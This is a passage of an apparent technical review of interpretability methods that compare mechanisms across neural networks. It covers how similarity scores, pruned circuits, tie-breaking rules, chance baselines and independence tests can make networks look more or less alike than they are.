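The similarity term also has a weakness, because it averages a head's activations over all prompts before comparing them. A name mover copies "Mary" in one sentence and "Anna" in another, and the average removes most of that variation. This may be why even a mismatched pair, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, scored as high as 0.765 on number sequences. DistilBERT was trained from a different teacher and has a different architecture. Since A can't exceed the average similarity, the pair's matched components must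 have averaged at least 0.765 in similarity, although nothing in their training made their coordinates correspond.

Many-to-one matching is the only explanation that anyone has tested on this pair. It has a good justification, since a student may merge two of its teacher's components. Haskins and Adams found, for example, that the student's MLP layer 4 resembles the teacher's layers 9 and 10 about equally. But it also lets every teacher component choose the best partner available, which should raise the score. When they required one-to-one pairs instead, the score on number sequences went *up*, from 0.865 to 0.893. That seems to clear many-to-one matching of blame, but the student has only 78 components, so a one-to-one matching presumably leaves half of the teacher's out of the average, including many that lack a good counterpart. (The baseline of 0.865 comes from 100 prompts. With 384 prompts,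 the same score was 0.945, so differences of a few hundredths between tasks may not mean much.)

CKA can stay high because a few directions dominate it. Suppose two layers share one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and each layer also has 100 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. With many inputs, CKA is 10,000/(10,000 + 100), or 0.99, even though the layers share only one of their 101 coordinates. If the information about which name to copy lies in the small coordinates, CKA will barely fall when that information is lost. For DistilGPT-2 this is an inference, though experiments on other models support it.

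The student's starting point probably matters too. DistilGPT-2 began with copies of about every other layer of its teacher rather than with random weights. The three pairs of heads that Haskins and Adams matched on number sequences each have the same head number in both models, which would happen by chance about once in 1,728 times if head numbers were arbitrary. Their closest match on the indirect-object task also kept its number (head 11, from layer 4 to layer 2), while the three matches whose numbers changed were weaker or noisier. The pattern is less clear in their BERT pair, where one of two matched heads changed its number.

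So the greater-than head may not have moved during distillation. The student's layer 4 may have started as a copy of the teacher's layer 9 and kept head 1 mostly intact. Neither study tested this, and it can't be the full explanation, because the teacher's layer 9 also contains two name movers, and if the student inherited them, it lost their function. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives when its chain of steps fits within the student's depth, but they note that two circuits in one pair of models are too few to establish this.

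Research on other student models suggests that copying and training both contribute to similarity. *Knowledge distillation for fast and accurate DNA sequence correction* (2022) describes a four-layer student initialized from four of its teacher's layers. After training, CKA still matched three student layers to the layers they came from, while the fourth resembled two teacher layers. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that a smaller image classifier became more similar to its teacher through distillation than through independent training. In *Latent-MOPD* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student had a CKA of 0.886 to 0.930 at the final layer with teachers from its own lineage before any distillation from them. The final layer also showed the largest drop in similarity. A CKA of 0.921 between related models is therefore weak evidence that distillation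 transferred anything.

### What deletion tests reveal about CKA and CCA

The concern about dominant directions dates back to at least 2021, when Ding, Denain and Steinhardt argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to those that don't. They deleted principal components (the directions along which activations vary) from a layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They counted the deletion as detected once the measured distance between the original and altered layers exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

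The table compares CKA with two alternatives. The first is PWCCA, a weighted version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose activations are as correlated as possible. The second is the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the error that remains after the best rotation of one network's activations onto the other's. For each measure, the table shows how much of BERT's last layer had to be deleted to reach the threshold, and how accurately a simple classifier could still read a sentence's sentiment from what was left. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing gives 50%.

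| Measure | Components deleted before it notices | Sentiment accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA looks best here, but it fails in the opposite direction. For two BERT models trained from different random seeds, it put layer 7 of one further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA handles this case well. The Procrustes distance was a reasonable compromise and did consistently well when Ding and colleagues checked whether larger distances go with larger differences in classifier accuracy. When they used the measures to predict how networks would perform on unusual data, none did significantly better than chance in one set of models.

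So CKA can be near 1 even when a reconstruction has lost nearly everything outside a few high-variance directions. It is unknown whether the Procrustes distance would have detected that DistilGPT-2 was missing name mover heads.

### Autoencoders that match but don't transfer

More recently, researchers have begun to compare the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in each network. The encoder detects which of several thousand features are present in a layer's activations, and the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per active feature. If most decoder directions for one network closely match directions for another, researchers often conclude that the networks have learned the same features.

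*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. But an autoencoder trained on one model could not accurately reconstruct the activations of another. Its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average, was negative from layer 2 onwards and as low as −2.11.

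Rotating the second model's activations before feeding them to the autoencoder raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The best rotation for each pair of models looked random. McCann concludes that the networks compute the same function in differently rotated coordinates, and that the decoder directions align while the encoder reads activations in the wrong coordinates.

The rotation result is useful, but this explanation of the decoder score is hard to accept, because a random rotation would also turn the decoder's directions. Among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine below 0.2, far below 0.9. Something other than shared features must make the columns match. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, and many columns may have barely moved. If so, the decoder score is even less informative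 than McCann suggests.

Good reconstruction after rotation is also weaker evidence than it looks. In McCann's control on small transformers that track nested brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations reached an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, close to the 0.976 to 0.990 of rotated activations from another network. Stricter comparisons gave lower figures. After rotation, a feature's activity in one Pythia model correlated with its activity in another at an average of only 0.25 to 0.44. The bracket networks have nearly identical outputs, but the effects of ablating ten components in one network correlated with the effects in another at 0.52 to 0.69, even after McCann had aligned their weights.

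Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied autoencoders trained on GPT-2 to both GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. They calculated a survival score from how each feature's activity correlates between the two models. The score was about 0.53 in the middle and late layers under proportional matching, well below the CKA for the same layers.

Testing whether part of one network works in another is more demanding than comparing directions, but it can also mislead. In model stitching, a researcher connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer and measures how well the hybrid performs. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, discuss earlier findings that such hybrids can work well even when the two networks rely on different visual cues. They propose training the connecting layer on artificial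 images that the first network can't distinguish from real ones. The second network may respond to these images quite differently, and the hybrid's outputs then match the second network's less often.

### Agreement in predictions and in attributions

Similar predictions can give a false impression of similar mechanisms. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models and found that they agreed more in their predictions than in their attributions, which measure how a model's confidence changes when part of the prompt is deleted. When the researchers deleted single words instead of whole sentences, agreement on attributions fell from 0.451 to 0.168, while agreement on predictions stayed at about 0.72.

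Noisy measurements alone could lower agreement, so two baselines were used to estimate the range that noise allows. For sentences, shuffled attributions gave an agreement of 0.175, and repeated measurements of the same model gave at least 0.913. The observed agreement was 0.451, well away from both.

Scores based on a model's internals were no better at showing a shared mechanism. Among the open models, the median agreement on which parts of the prompt receive attention was 0.904, but attention in one model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence also shifted the final-layer activations by similar amounts in different models (agreement of 0.843), but agreement on how far the shift pointed towards "true" or "false" was only 0.201.

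Predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons across several sets of questions. The order reversed among questions with the answer "true" that both models got right, where the median agreement was 0.214 for predictions and 0.559 for attributions. But selecting questions this way narrows the range of confidence, which tends to lower the agreement between predictions, so the reversal doesn't show that attributions are generally easier to match.

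### Scores as screening tools

The best defence of similarity scores is that they show where to look more closely. Chlenski and colleagues call agreement in predictions "a useful screen" and recommend reporting agreement in attributions whenever someone uses one model to explain another. Klabunde and colleagues similarly advise combining measures of activations with measures of outputs. In *Latent-MOPD*, CKA guided the choice of which layers a student should imitate, but the final choice came from training experiments.

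A more specific screen can pick out the prompts on which one model predicts another well. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o, a closed one. They ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's own answer, measured by Qwen's response to an intervention. In the top third, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest and 29% for guessing. Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help.

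Haskins and Adams's score ranked three teacher–student pairs in the same order under every variant of the formula they tried. They recommend using it, alongside a measure of how much ablation reduces each one's performance, to choose among students that do a task about equally well. Requiring similar performance would have ruled out DistilGPT-2 on the indirect-object task before anyone computed a score. But their experiments include only one student per teacher, so they don't show whether the highest-scoring of several equally accurate students shares the most of its teacher's mechanism.

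## Whether a circuit depends on how it was extracted

Someone who wants more than a similarity score usually extracts a circuit from each network and compares the two. If the circuits differ, the networks may differ, but the difference may also come from the extraction. Extraction is a search with many settings, and two searches of the same network can return different circuits.

Sometimes the network itself has changed. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons that ranked lowest in magnitude. All 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit survived, but the name movers' contributions changed sign, and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. Comparing only the lists of heads could have missed this change.

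The opposite error, where one network yields two different circuits, is harder to catch. Some of the clearest evidence comes from networks that researchers designed to be easy to interpret.

### Pruned circuits in sparse models

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, which should be among the easiest networks to extract circuits from. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, reducing the share they kept over the first half of training. Each neuron ends up with only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

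They then looked for circuits on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. A node is a single neuron, attention head channel, or place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Pruning gives every node a number τ. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its output stays fixed at its average over the training text. An optimiser adjusts all the τ values to minimise

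task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. The on/off switch has no useful slope, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place. Finally, the procedure adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which means that the circuit gives the right continuation a probability of about 86% on a geometric average.

At any given task loss, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a comparable loss on ordinary training text. Removing a circuit severely damaged the network's performance on the task. When announcing the work, Leo Gao described the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent", meaning that the same circuit serves for every prompt in a task.

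The most convincing evidence that a pruned circuit can describe the whole network comes from a task in which the model closes a list with one bracket or two. In the circuit, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the full model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make it close a flat list with two. Both predictions came true, and the first also held in the unpruned model. But this was one of three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand, spending about a day on each, and they chose the three because they seemed simple.

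In their experiments, learned pruning found far smaller circuits than picking nodes by attribution did, in the same kind of model and at every target loss. So a circuit's size depends on the search method as well as the network.

The choice of ablation can change which steps appear in the circuit. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place. If an analyst patches in activations from a paired prompt with the same variable name but the other type, the nodes that copy the name look unnecessary, because the name is the same in both prompts. Replacing activations with their average over all training text removes the name, and the same nodes then matter. Two analysts who use different ablations could therefore report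 different algorithms for the same network.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that setting the nodes outside a circuit to their averages is a lenient test. Causal scrubbing is stricter, because it requires the circuit to keep working when every node outside it takes a value from some other text. They found this much harder to satisfy and describe their circuits as "by no means maximally faithful".

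### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace them. Bridges are meant to let a sparse model serve as a surrogate for an existing dense model.

The bridges translate activations in both directions, so parts of the two models can be combined into hybrids. A four-layer model has eight parts, an attention part and an MLP part in each layer. Either model can supply each part, which gives 256 possible combinations. Training covers only the combinations that switch between models once, which Gao and colleagues describe as a first approximation to covering them all.

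They tested the bridges by changing a node in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. In one test, the dense model was about to close a string that began with a double quotation mark. They measured how the activation of the sparse node for quotation mark type differs between single and double marks, then used the bridge to convert that difference into a change in the dense model's activations. As they strengthened the change, the dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

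This intervention on the dense model shows that it has a direction for the type of quotation mark and that later layers use it. It doesn't show that the dense model computes this direction with two neurons and reads it with one head, as the sparse circuit does. Gao and colleagues also point out that the difficulty of predicting each token has a correlation of 0.93 between sparse and dense models, compared with 0.94 between two dense models, but this compares only the models' outputs.

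### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly replicated. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether they reflected what the unpruned models were doing, and found four problems.

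The first came from a task in which the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a nonsensical pattern that the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, though it used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

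The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says, but 30 nodes is still very few. Even with only 10,000 nodes to choose from, the optimiser has more than 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30, and some of them will produce a behaviour that the full network never shows.

Another problem is that an analyst reading the pruned circuit would miss how the original model locates the name. In the original model, one head does this by attending strongly to the name. The pruned circuit used the same head but kept none of the nodes that control where it attends, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept for copying responded only to names.

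Some nodes also represented different things after pruning. One node separated questions from statements in a pruned model but not in the original. Another responded to male names before pruning and to female names after. This can happen because a node's activation depends on the nodes that feed it, and pruning replaces most of those with constants.

The last problem is the most serious for comparing networks. Drori used a simplified indirect-object task with sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". In every sentence used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so two rules fit equally well:

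- use the pronoun that matches the first name
- use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name

The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender sentences and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, which means they followed the second rule.

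If an analyst had run this procedure once on an original and once on an exact copy, the two circuits could have followed opposite rules. The small drop from 0.89 to 0.81 may mean that a minor part of the original gives the second name some weight, and that pruning sometimes keeps only this part. The resulting circuit would still badly misdescribe the model.

### Ablation and normalisation

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says the results have little bearing on whether training sparse models is a promising idea. The circuits came from Drori's own small models, so they don't show that the published Python circuits have the same faults. Drori also set pruned nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits in most cases, but in hindsight averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages,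 the circuits for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. One commenter was surprised that zero gave smaller circuits, and reported that it had generally given larger ones in their own group's experiments.

Drori tried measuring faithfulness directly by checking how many of the 20 most important nodes in the original appeared in the circuit. Every circuit did badly, but many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and may only have kept activations in their normal range, so Drori doesn't fully trust this measure either.

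Part of the trouble may come from normalisation. Before predicting the next word, the model rescales its residual stream to a standard length. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 towards the right answer, and everything else in the stream has a length of 100. After rescaling to length 1, the push towards the right answer is about 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and shrinks everything else to a length of 5, the push becomes 1/√26, or about 0.2. The push roughly doubles despite the loss of nine nodes, because pruning also shrank the rest of the stream.

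The remedy is to freeze the scale, so that the pruned model divides by the same length as the original did on that input. In the example, the single node's push falls to about 0.01, and the circuit needs the other nine nodes again. Drori found that freezing led to much larger circuits. These handled same-gender sentences better in a wider model but worse in a narrower one, and Drori could not explain the worse result. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once per model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings might explain the difference.

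Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures when pruning large graphs, because the optimiser can choose removals whose effects combine to give the desired answer. The commenter recommended adversarial ablation, which would also remove the need to freeze the normalisation. This seems right in principle, but nobody in the discussion reported trying it on these circuits.

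*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, tries to explain individual weights over the whole training distribution instead of pruning for a single task. This makes it less likely that an explanation works only on a narrow set of prompts.

Extraction tools that do no pruning can distort a circuit too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps with the same output. That would be a serious problem for checking a student with fewer layers than its teacher, because flattening the teacher's chain could make the two models look alike.

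### When a tie rule creates the overlap

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studies the same issue in networks that write proof steps in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. A simple task is to prove "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q, and a combined task is to prove "(p and q) or r" from the same two proofs. The names and irrelevant premises vary at random, but the rules stay fixed, so a change in the task can't explain any difference between two circuits.

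They trained dense and sparse versions of one architecture, with 8 layers of 128 attention heads. They mainly compared a dense network with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero, both after reinforcement learning. For each network they listed the ten highest-scoring heads and, separately, the ten highest-scoring groups of connections, then calculated the overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the lists.

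| What they compared | Prompts both networks solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by a fixed rule | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups of connections, expected by chance | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The top two rows use the same circuits and scores. A head's score is the number of circuit connections that pass through it, and many heads tie. The fixed rule takes tied heads in the order the software numbers them. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for first place in both networks. The fixed rule picks the same first ten in both, which gives an overlap of 1. If we instead draw ten of the 100 at random for each network, the two lists share one head on average, and the overlap is about 0.05.

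An ordinary significance test did not reveal this. Sheng and Fu compared the 0.666 with random selections from the heads that appeared in any of the lists. Random selection gave only 0.199, and the probability of it producing a result as high as theirs was below 0.001. The test correctly ruled out random selection, but the high result came from the numbering, not a shared mechanism.

The low overlap with random ties isn't evidence of different mechanisms either, because Sheng and Fu identify heads by layer and number, and corresponding heads in two networks can have different numbers. Another of their tests has the same problem. They ablated all 1,024 heads one at a time and ranked them by the damage. The overlap between the two networks' top tens was 0.006, where chance would give 0.005, but two copies of the same network could score just as low if the heads in one were shuffled.

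Groups of connections are a fairer basis for comparison, because they depend on the layer and type of each component and not on its number. The overlap between the dense and 75% sparse networks was 0.163, close to the chance level of 0.155 in the table. That chance level comes from a baseline that favours high-scoring groups. A baseline that treats all candidate groups equally gives 0.126, and the overlap is then significant at the 5% level. At the other levels of sparsity, the overlap was above even the table's stricter baseline. With 50% of weights set to zero, for example, it was 0.326 against 0.186.

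Sheng and Fu also extracted circuits twice from the same network, and the overlap between groups of connections was only 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse network, chance gave 0.75 to 0.77, presumably because there were few groups to choose from. The order of the groups was more informative, because its agreement was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 expected by chance. These runs used different checkpoints and a different implementation from the main comparison, so 0.8 is only a rough guide to the highest overlap to expect there.

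Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of their circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction and when they treated a head's queries and keys as separate nodes, but it changed with the permitted loss. At a limit of 0.04, the largest circuits came from networks that had first learned both simple and combined proofs. At 0.08 and above, they came from networks that had first learned only simple proofs.

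Ablation can show whether a difference between extracted circuits matters. In the 75% sparse network, Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for the simple tasks it builds on. Accuracy fell on all five combined tasks, in one case from 97.5% to 29.5%, and stayed above 99% on the simple ones. In the dense network, the same procedure had little or no effect on three of the five combined tasks. The extraction had therefore found components that the combined tasks depend on in the sparse network, but an analyst could not assume the same for the dense one.

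### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

The size of the units matters as much as the rules for choosing them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The units were either whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) or single MLP neurons. Li and Subramani scored the units with either EAP-IG or relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the slopes differently, and kept the top 10% in each circuit.

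A circuit is consistent if it contains mostly the same units from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani measured this as the share of a prompt's circuit made up of units that appear in at least half of the task's circuits. A circuit is specific if it matters more for its own task than for others. They measured this by comparing how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with how much it lost when they ablated another task's.

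| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring share of a prompt's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components are consistent but hardly specific, and circuits made of neurons are the reverse. Li and Subramani tried features from a sparse autoencoder in one model, and these behaved much like neurons. There were exceptions, such as the indirect-object task, where ablating the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

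The lack of specificity comes largely from MLP layers. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 were MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers may do general work that every task needs. If so, the overlap is a real property of the model, but an original and a surrogate could share most of their components on a task simply because both use their MLP layers for every task.

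Their comparison of scoring methods is the most direct evidence that a circuit depends on how it was extracted. For the same task in the same model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when EAP-IG scored both. An analyst who used one method on the original and the other on the surrogate could therefore find less overlap between two identical networks than EAP-IG alone gives for tasks as different as addition and answering science questions.

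If only about 4% of a prompt's neuron circuit recurs across most prompts, circuits from two different sets of prompts may differ a lot even within one network. An analyst comparing neuron circuits should therefore give both networks the same prompts, pair the neurons of one network with those of the other, and then compare the circuits prompt by prompt.

### What to hold fixed

A difference between two circuits is evidence about the networks only if both extractions used the same prompts, units, scoring method and replacement values for ablated parts, and handled normalisation the same way. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report how ties are broken and whether queries and keys count as separate nodes, details that papers often omit.

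The stopping rule is harder to hold fixed, because the same limit can be stricter for one network than for another. Suppose the original has a task loss of 0.02, its student has a loss of 0.14, and the analyst prunes both until the loss reaches 0.15. Pruning can remove many useful nodes from the original before it reaches the limit, but almost none from the student, so the student's circuit will look larger even if both networks use the same mechanism. It is better to require each circuit to recover the same share of its own network's performance, and to repeat the comparison at several shares, since Sheng and Fu's ranking changed with the limit.

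Identical search settings can also favour one network. Gao and colleagues retuned their pruning for every combination of model and task, using 256 runs each time, and early runs generally gave poor results. If an analyst tunes the search on the original and reuses the settings on the surrogate, the surrogate's circuit may be worse only because the search wasn't tuned for it. Giving both networks the same amount of tuning seems fairer than giving them the same settings. Several random seeds for each network are also necessary, as Drori's 77 circuits show.

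Even a perfectly matched extraction procedure can make the same mistake in both networks. Pruning flexible enough to find a circuit for a nonsense task could find similar circuits in two networks that have little in common. An analyst who has a bridge, or another trustworthy map between the networks, can avoid this by extracting a circuit only once. The analyst uses that circuit to choose which parts to change, makes the same change in both full networks, and compares their responses. If the circuit is wrong, the test may be uninformative, but a second extraction can't have caused any difference in the responses.

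## What baselines and controls a comparison needs

Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.163 between two networks' circuits, which is hard to interpret without knowing that the chance level is 0.155. Likewise, whether a cosine of 0.3 or a CKA of 0.9 is high depends on the scores for unrelated networks and for the original compared with itself.

### The best of many random matches

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream. A cosine of 0.13 would be surprising for two directions picked in advance, but a matching procedure picks each neuron's best partner from the 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer. The largest of 3,072 random cosines is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, so each neuron's best match will have a cosine of about 0.13 even if the two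 layers have nothing in common.

A best-match score such as MMCS therefore has a chance level of about 0.13 at this size, and a much higher one in small spaces. In the smallest toy model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each column has only two dimensions and is matched to the closest of 20 components. With 20 random directions in a plane, the closest is typically about 9° away, which gives an MMCS of about 0.98, so the decomposition's score of 1.000 is barely above chance. The better evidence is that 15 of the 20 components shrank to almost nothing, which random components would not do.

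These calculations assume that directions are equally likely to point anywhere, which isn't true of trained weights. If all the neurons in both layers share a component in one direction that accounts for half of each weight vector's squared length, unrelated neurons have an average cosine of 0.5. If the weights vary within only 50 of the 768 dimensions, the best of 3,072 unrelated candidates reaches a cosine of nearly 0.5. No formula gives the strength of these effects in a particular network, so an analyst has to measure the chance level on real networks that are unrelated in the respect being tested. The scores from these comparisons form the null distribution.

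### Chance levels for activation scores

Scores based on activations are also above zero when the activations are unrelated. For unrelated random activations with d coordinates and n inputs, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.43 for 768 coordinates and 1,000 inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this effect makes wider networks look more alike. The bias correction that Faumi and Sumanathilaka used removes most of it. The paper also shows that deeper networks look more alike if the analyst reports the best-matching pair of layers, since there are more pairs to choose from. GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2 have 72 such pairs.

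Their remedy works with any similarity score:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations on one text line up with the other network's activations on a different text. Recompute the score, and repeat this about 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

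With a threshold of 0.45, a raw score of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.27. If the analyst reports the best pair of layers, every shuffle has to repeat the search over all pairs, because calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best still inflates the result.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Earlier work had found that CKA rises with the language model's ability, but calibration reduced that correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a different measure, which checks whether two networks give each input the same nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration with 500 shuffles.

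Shuffling the inputs gives the score two networks would get if their activations were unrelated. Almost any two competent language models will beat that score on the same text, so beating it is weak evidence that a surrogate matches the original. There is also no fixed CKA threshold for related models. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared the chat version of Llama 2 with other models fine-tuned from Llama 2. CKA was 0.74 for a model fine-tuned on 370 million tokens and 0.998 for one fine-tuned on 13 billion.

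### A test for shared starting weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from independent random weights. Random initialisation treats all the hidden units in a layer alike, and so does ordinary training. If someone shuffled the units before training, the result would be the same trained network with its units shuffled. An unrelated model is therefore no more likely to resemble the other in its actual order than in any shuffled order. A fine-tuned model keeps its units in the order of its base model, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. The test has four steps:

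1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, without aligning them.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model, moving their incoming and outgoing weights together so that its function stays the same.
3. Measure the similarity again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 T times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the real one)/(T + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs the two models' units by cosine similarity, then uses a rank correlation to check whether the pairing preserves the units' order. This version can give p-values too small for a computer's standard number format.

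Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture, which form 210 pairs. It detected all 69 related pairs, including the pair of Llama 2 and a model derived from it by training on 750 billion more tokens. Comparing outputs did not separate related from unrelated pairs. The outputs of Code Llama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, were further from Llama 2's than the outputs of two independently trained models were.

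Anyone can defeat this test by reordering a model's units, and an extracted copy will have its units in an arbitrary order anyway. A second version of the test works regardless of the units' order. Each hidden unit in these models has two sets of input weights, called gate and up, and multiplies the two results, so a reordering that preserves the function has to move both sets together. Zhu and colleagues pair the units of the two models by their gate activations, pair them again by their up activations, and check whether the two pairings agree. They agree in related models, but no more than chance in unrelated ones.

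This version of the test is unproven, but its results look like p-values. They were close to zero for all the related pairs and spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs. As a harder control, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random weights. The test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at four checkpoints. They count none of these as a false positive, which is reasonable, but the values fell steadily, so the control is worth repeating on models trained for longer.

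Neither a finding of independence nor a finding of dependence settles whether two networks use the same mechanisms. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a student that starts from its own random weights and learns from its teacher's outputs is independent of the teacher, even if it has learned the same circuits. GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2 share starting weights, and the test gave about 10⁻⁶³ for them, but DistilGPT-2, the student, still lost the indirect-object circuit.

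The test is more useful for finding which layers correspond. Zhu and colleagues ran it on every pair of layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B to work out which layers Meta kept when it pruned the larger model to make the smaller one. The same approach could show whether DistilGPT-2's layer 4 started as a copy of its teacher's layer 9.

### Networks with a known answer

A baseline shows whether a score is unusual, but not whether the score measures mechanism. To test that, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know.

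*Tracr* (2023) provides a compiler that turns a short, readable program into transformer weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the program from the compiled weights. The model reproduced just over 30% of the programs exactly, but over 70% of the programs it wrote computed the right function. So in roughly 40% of cases, it wrote a different program with the same outputs. Some of these may differ only trivially from the original, but a check on outputs would have passed all of them.

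Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained to contain a known circuit while having ordinary-looking weights. Eighty-five implement compiled programs, and one implements a simplified indirect-object circuit. The training assigns each step of the program to a part of the network. Swapping that part's activations between two inputs must have the same effect on the output as swapping that step's value in the program, and swapping the activations of any unassigned part must not change the output. An earlier method lacked the second requirement, so a network trained with it to compute 3x + 2 could pass every swap in its assigned part while other parts also contributed to the answer.

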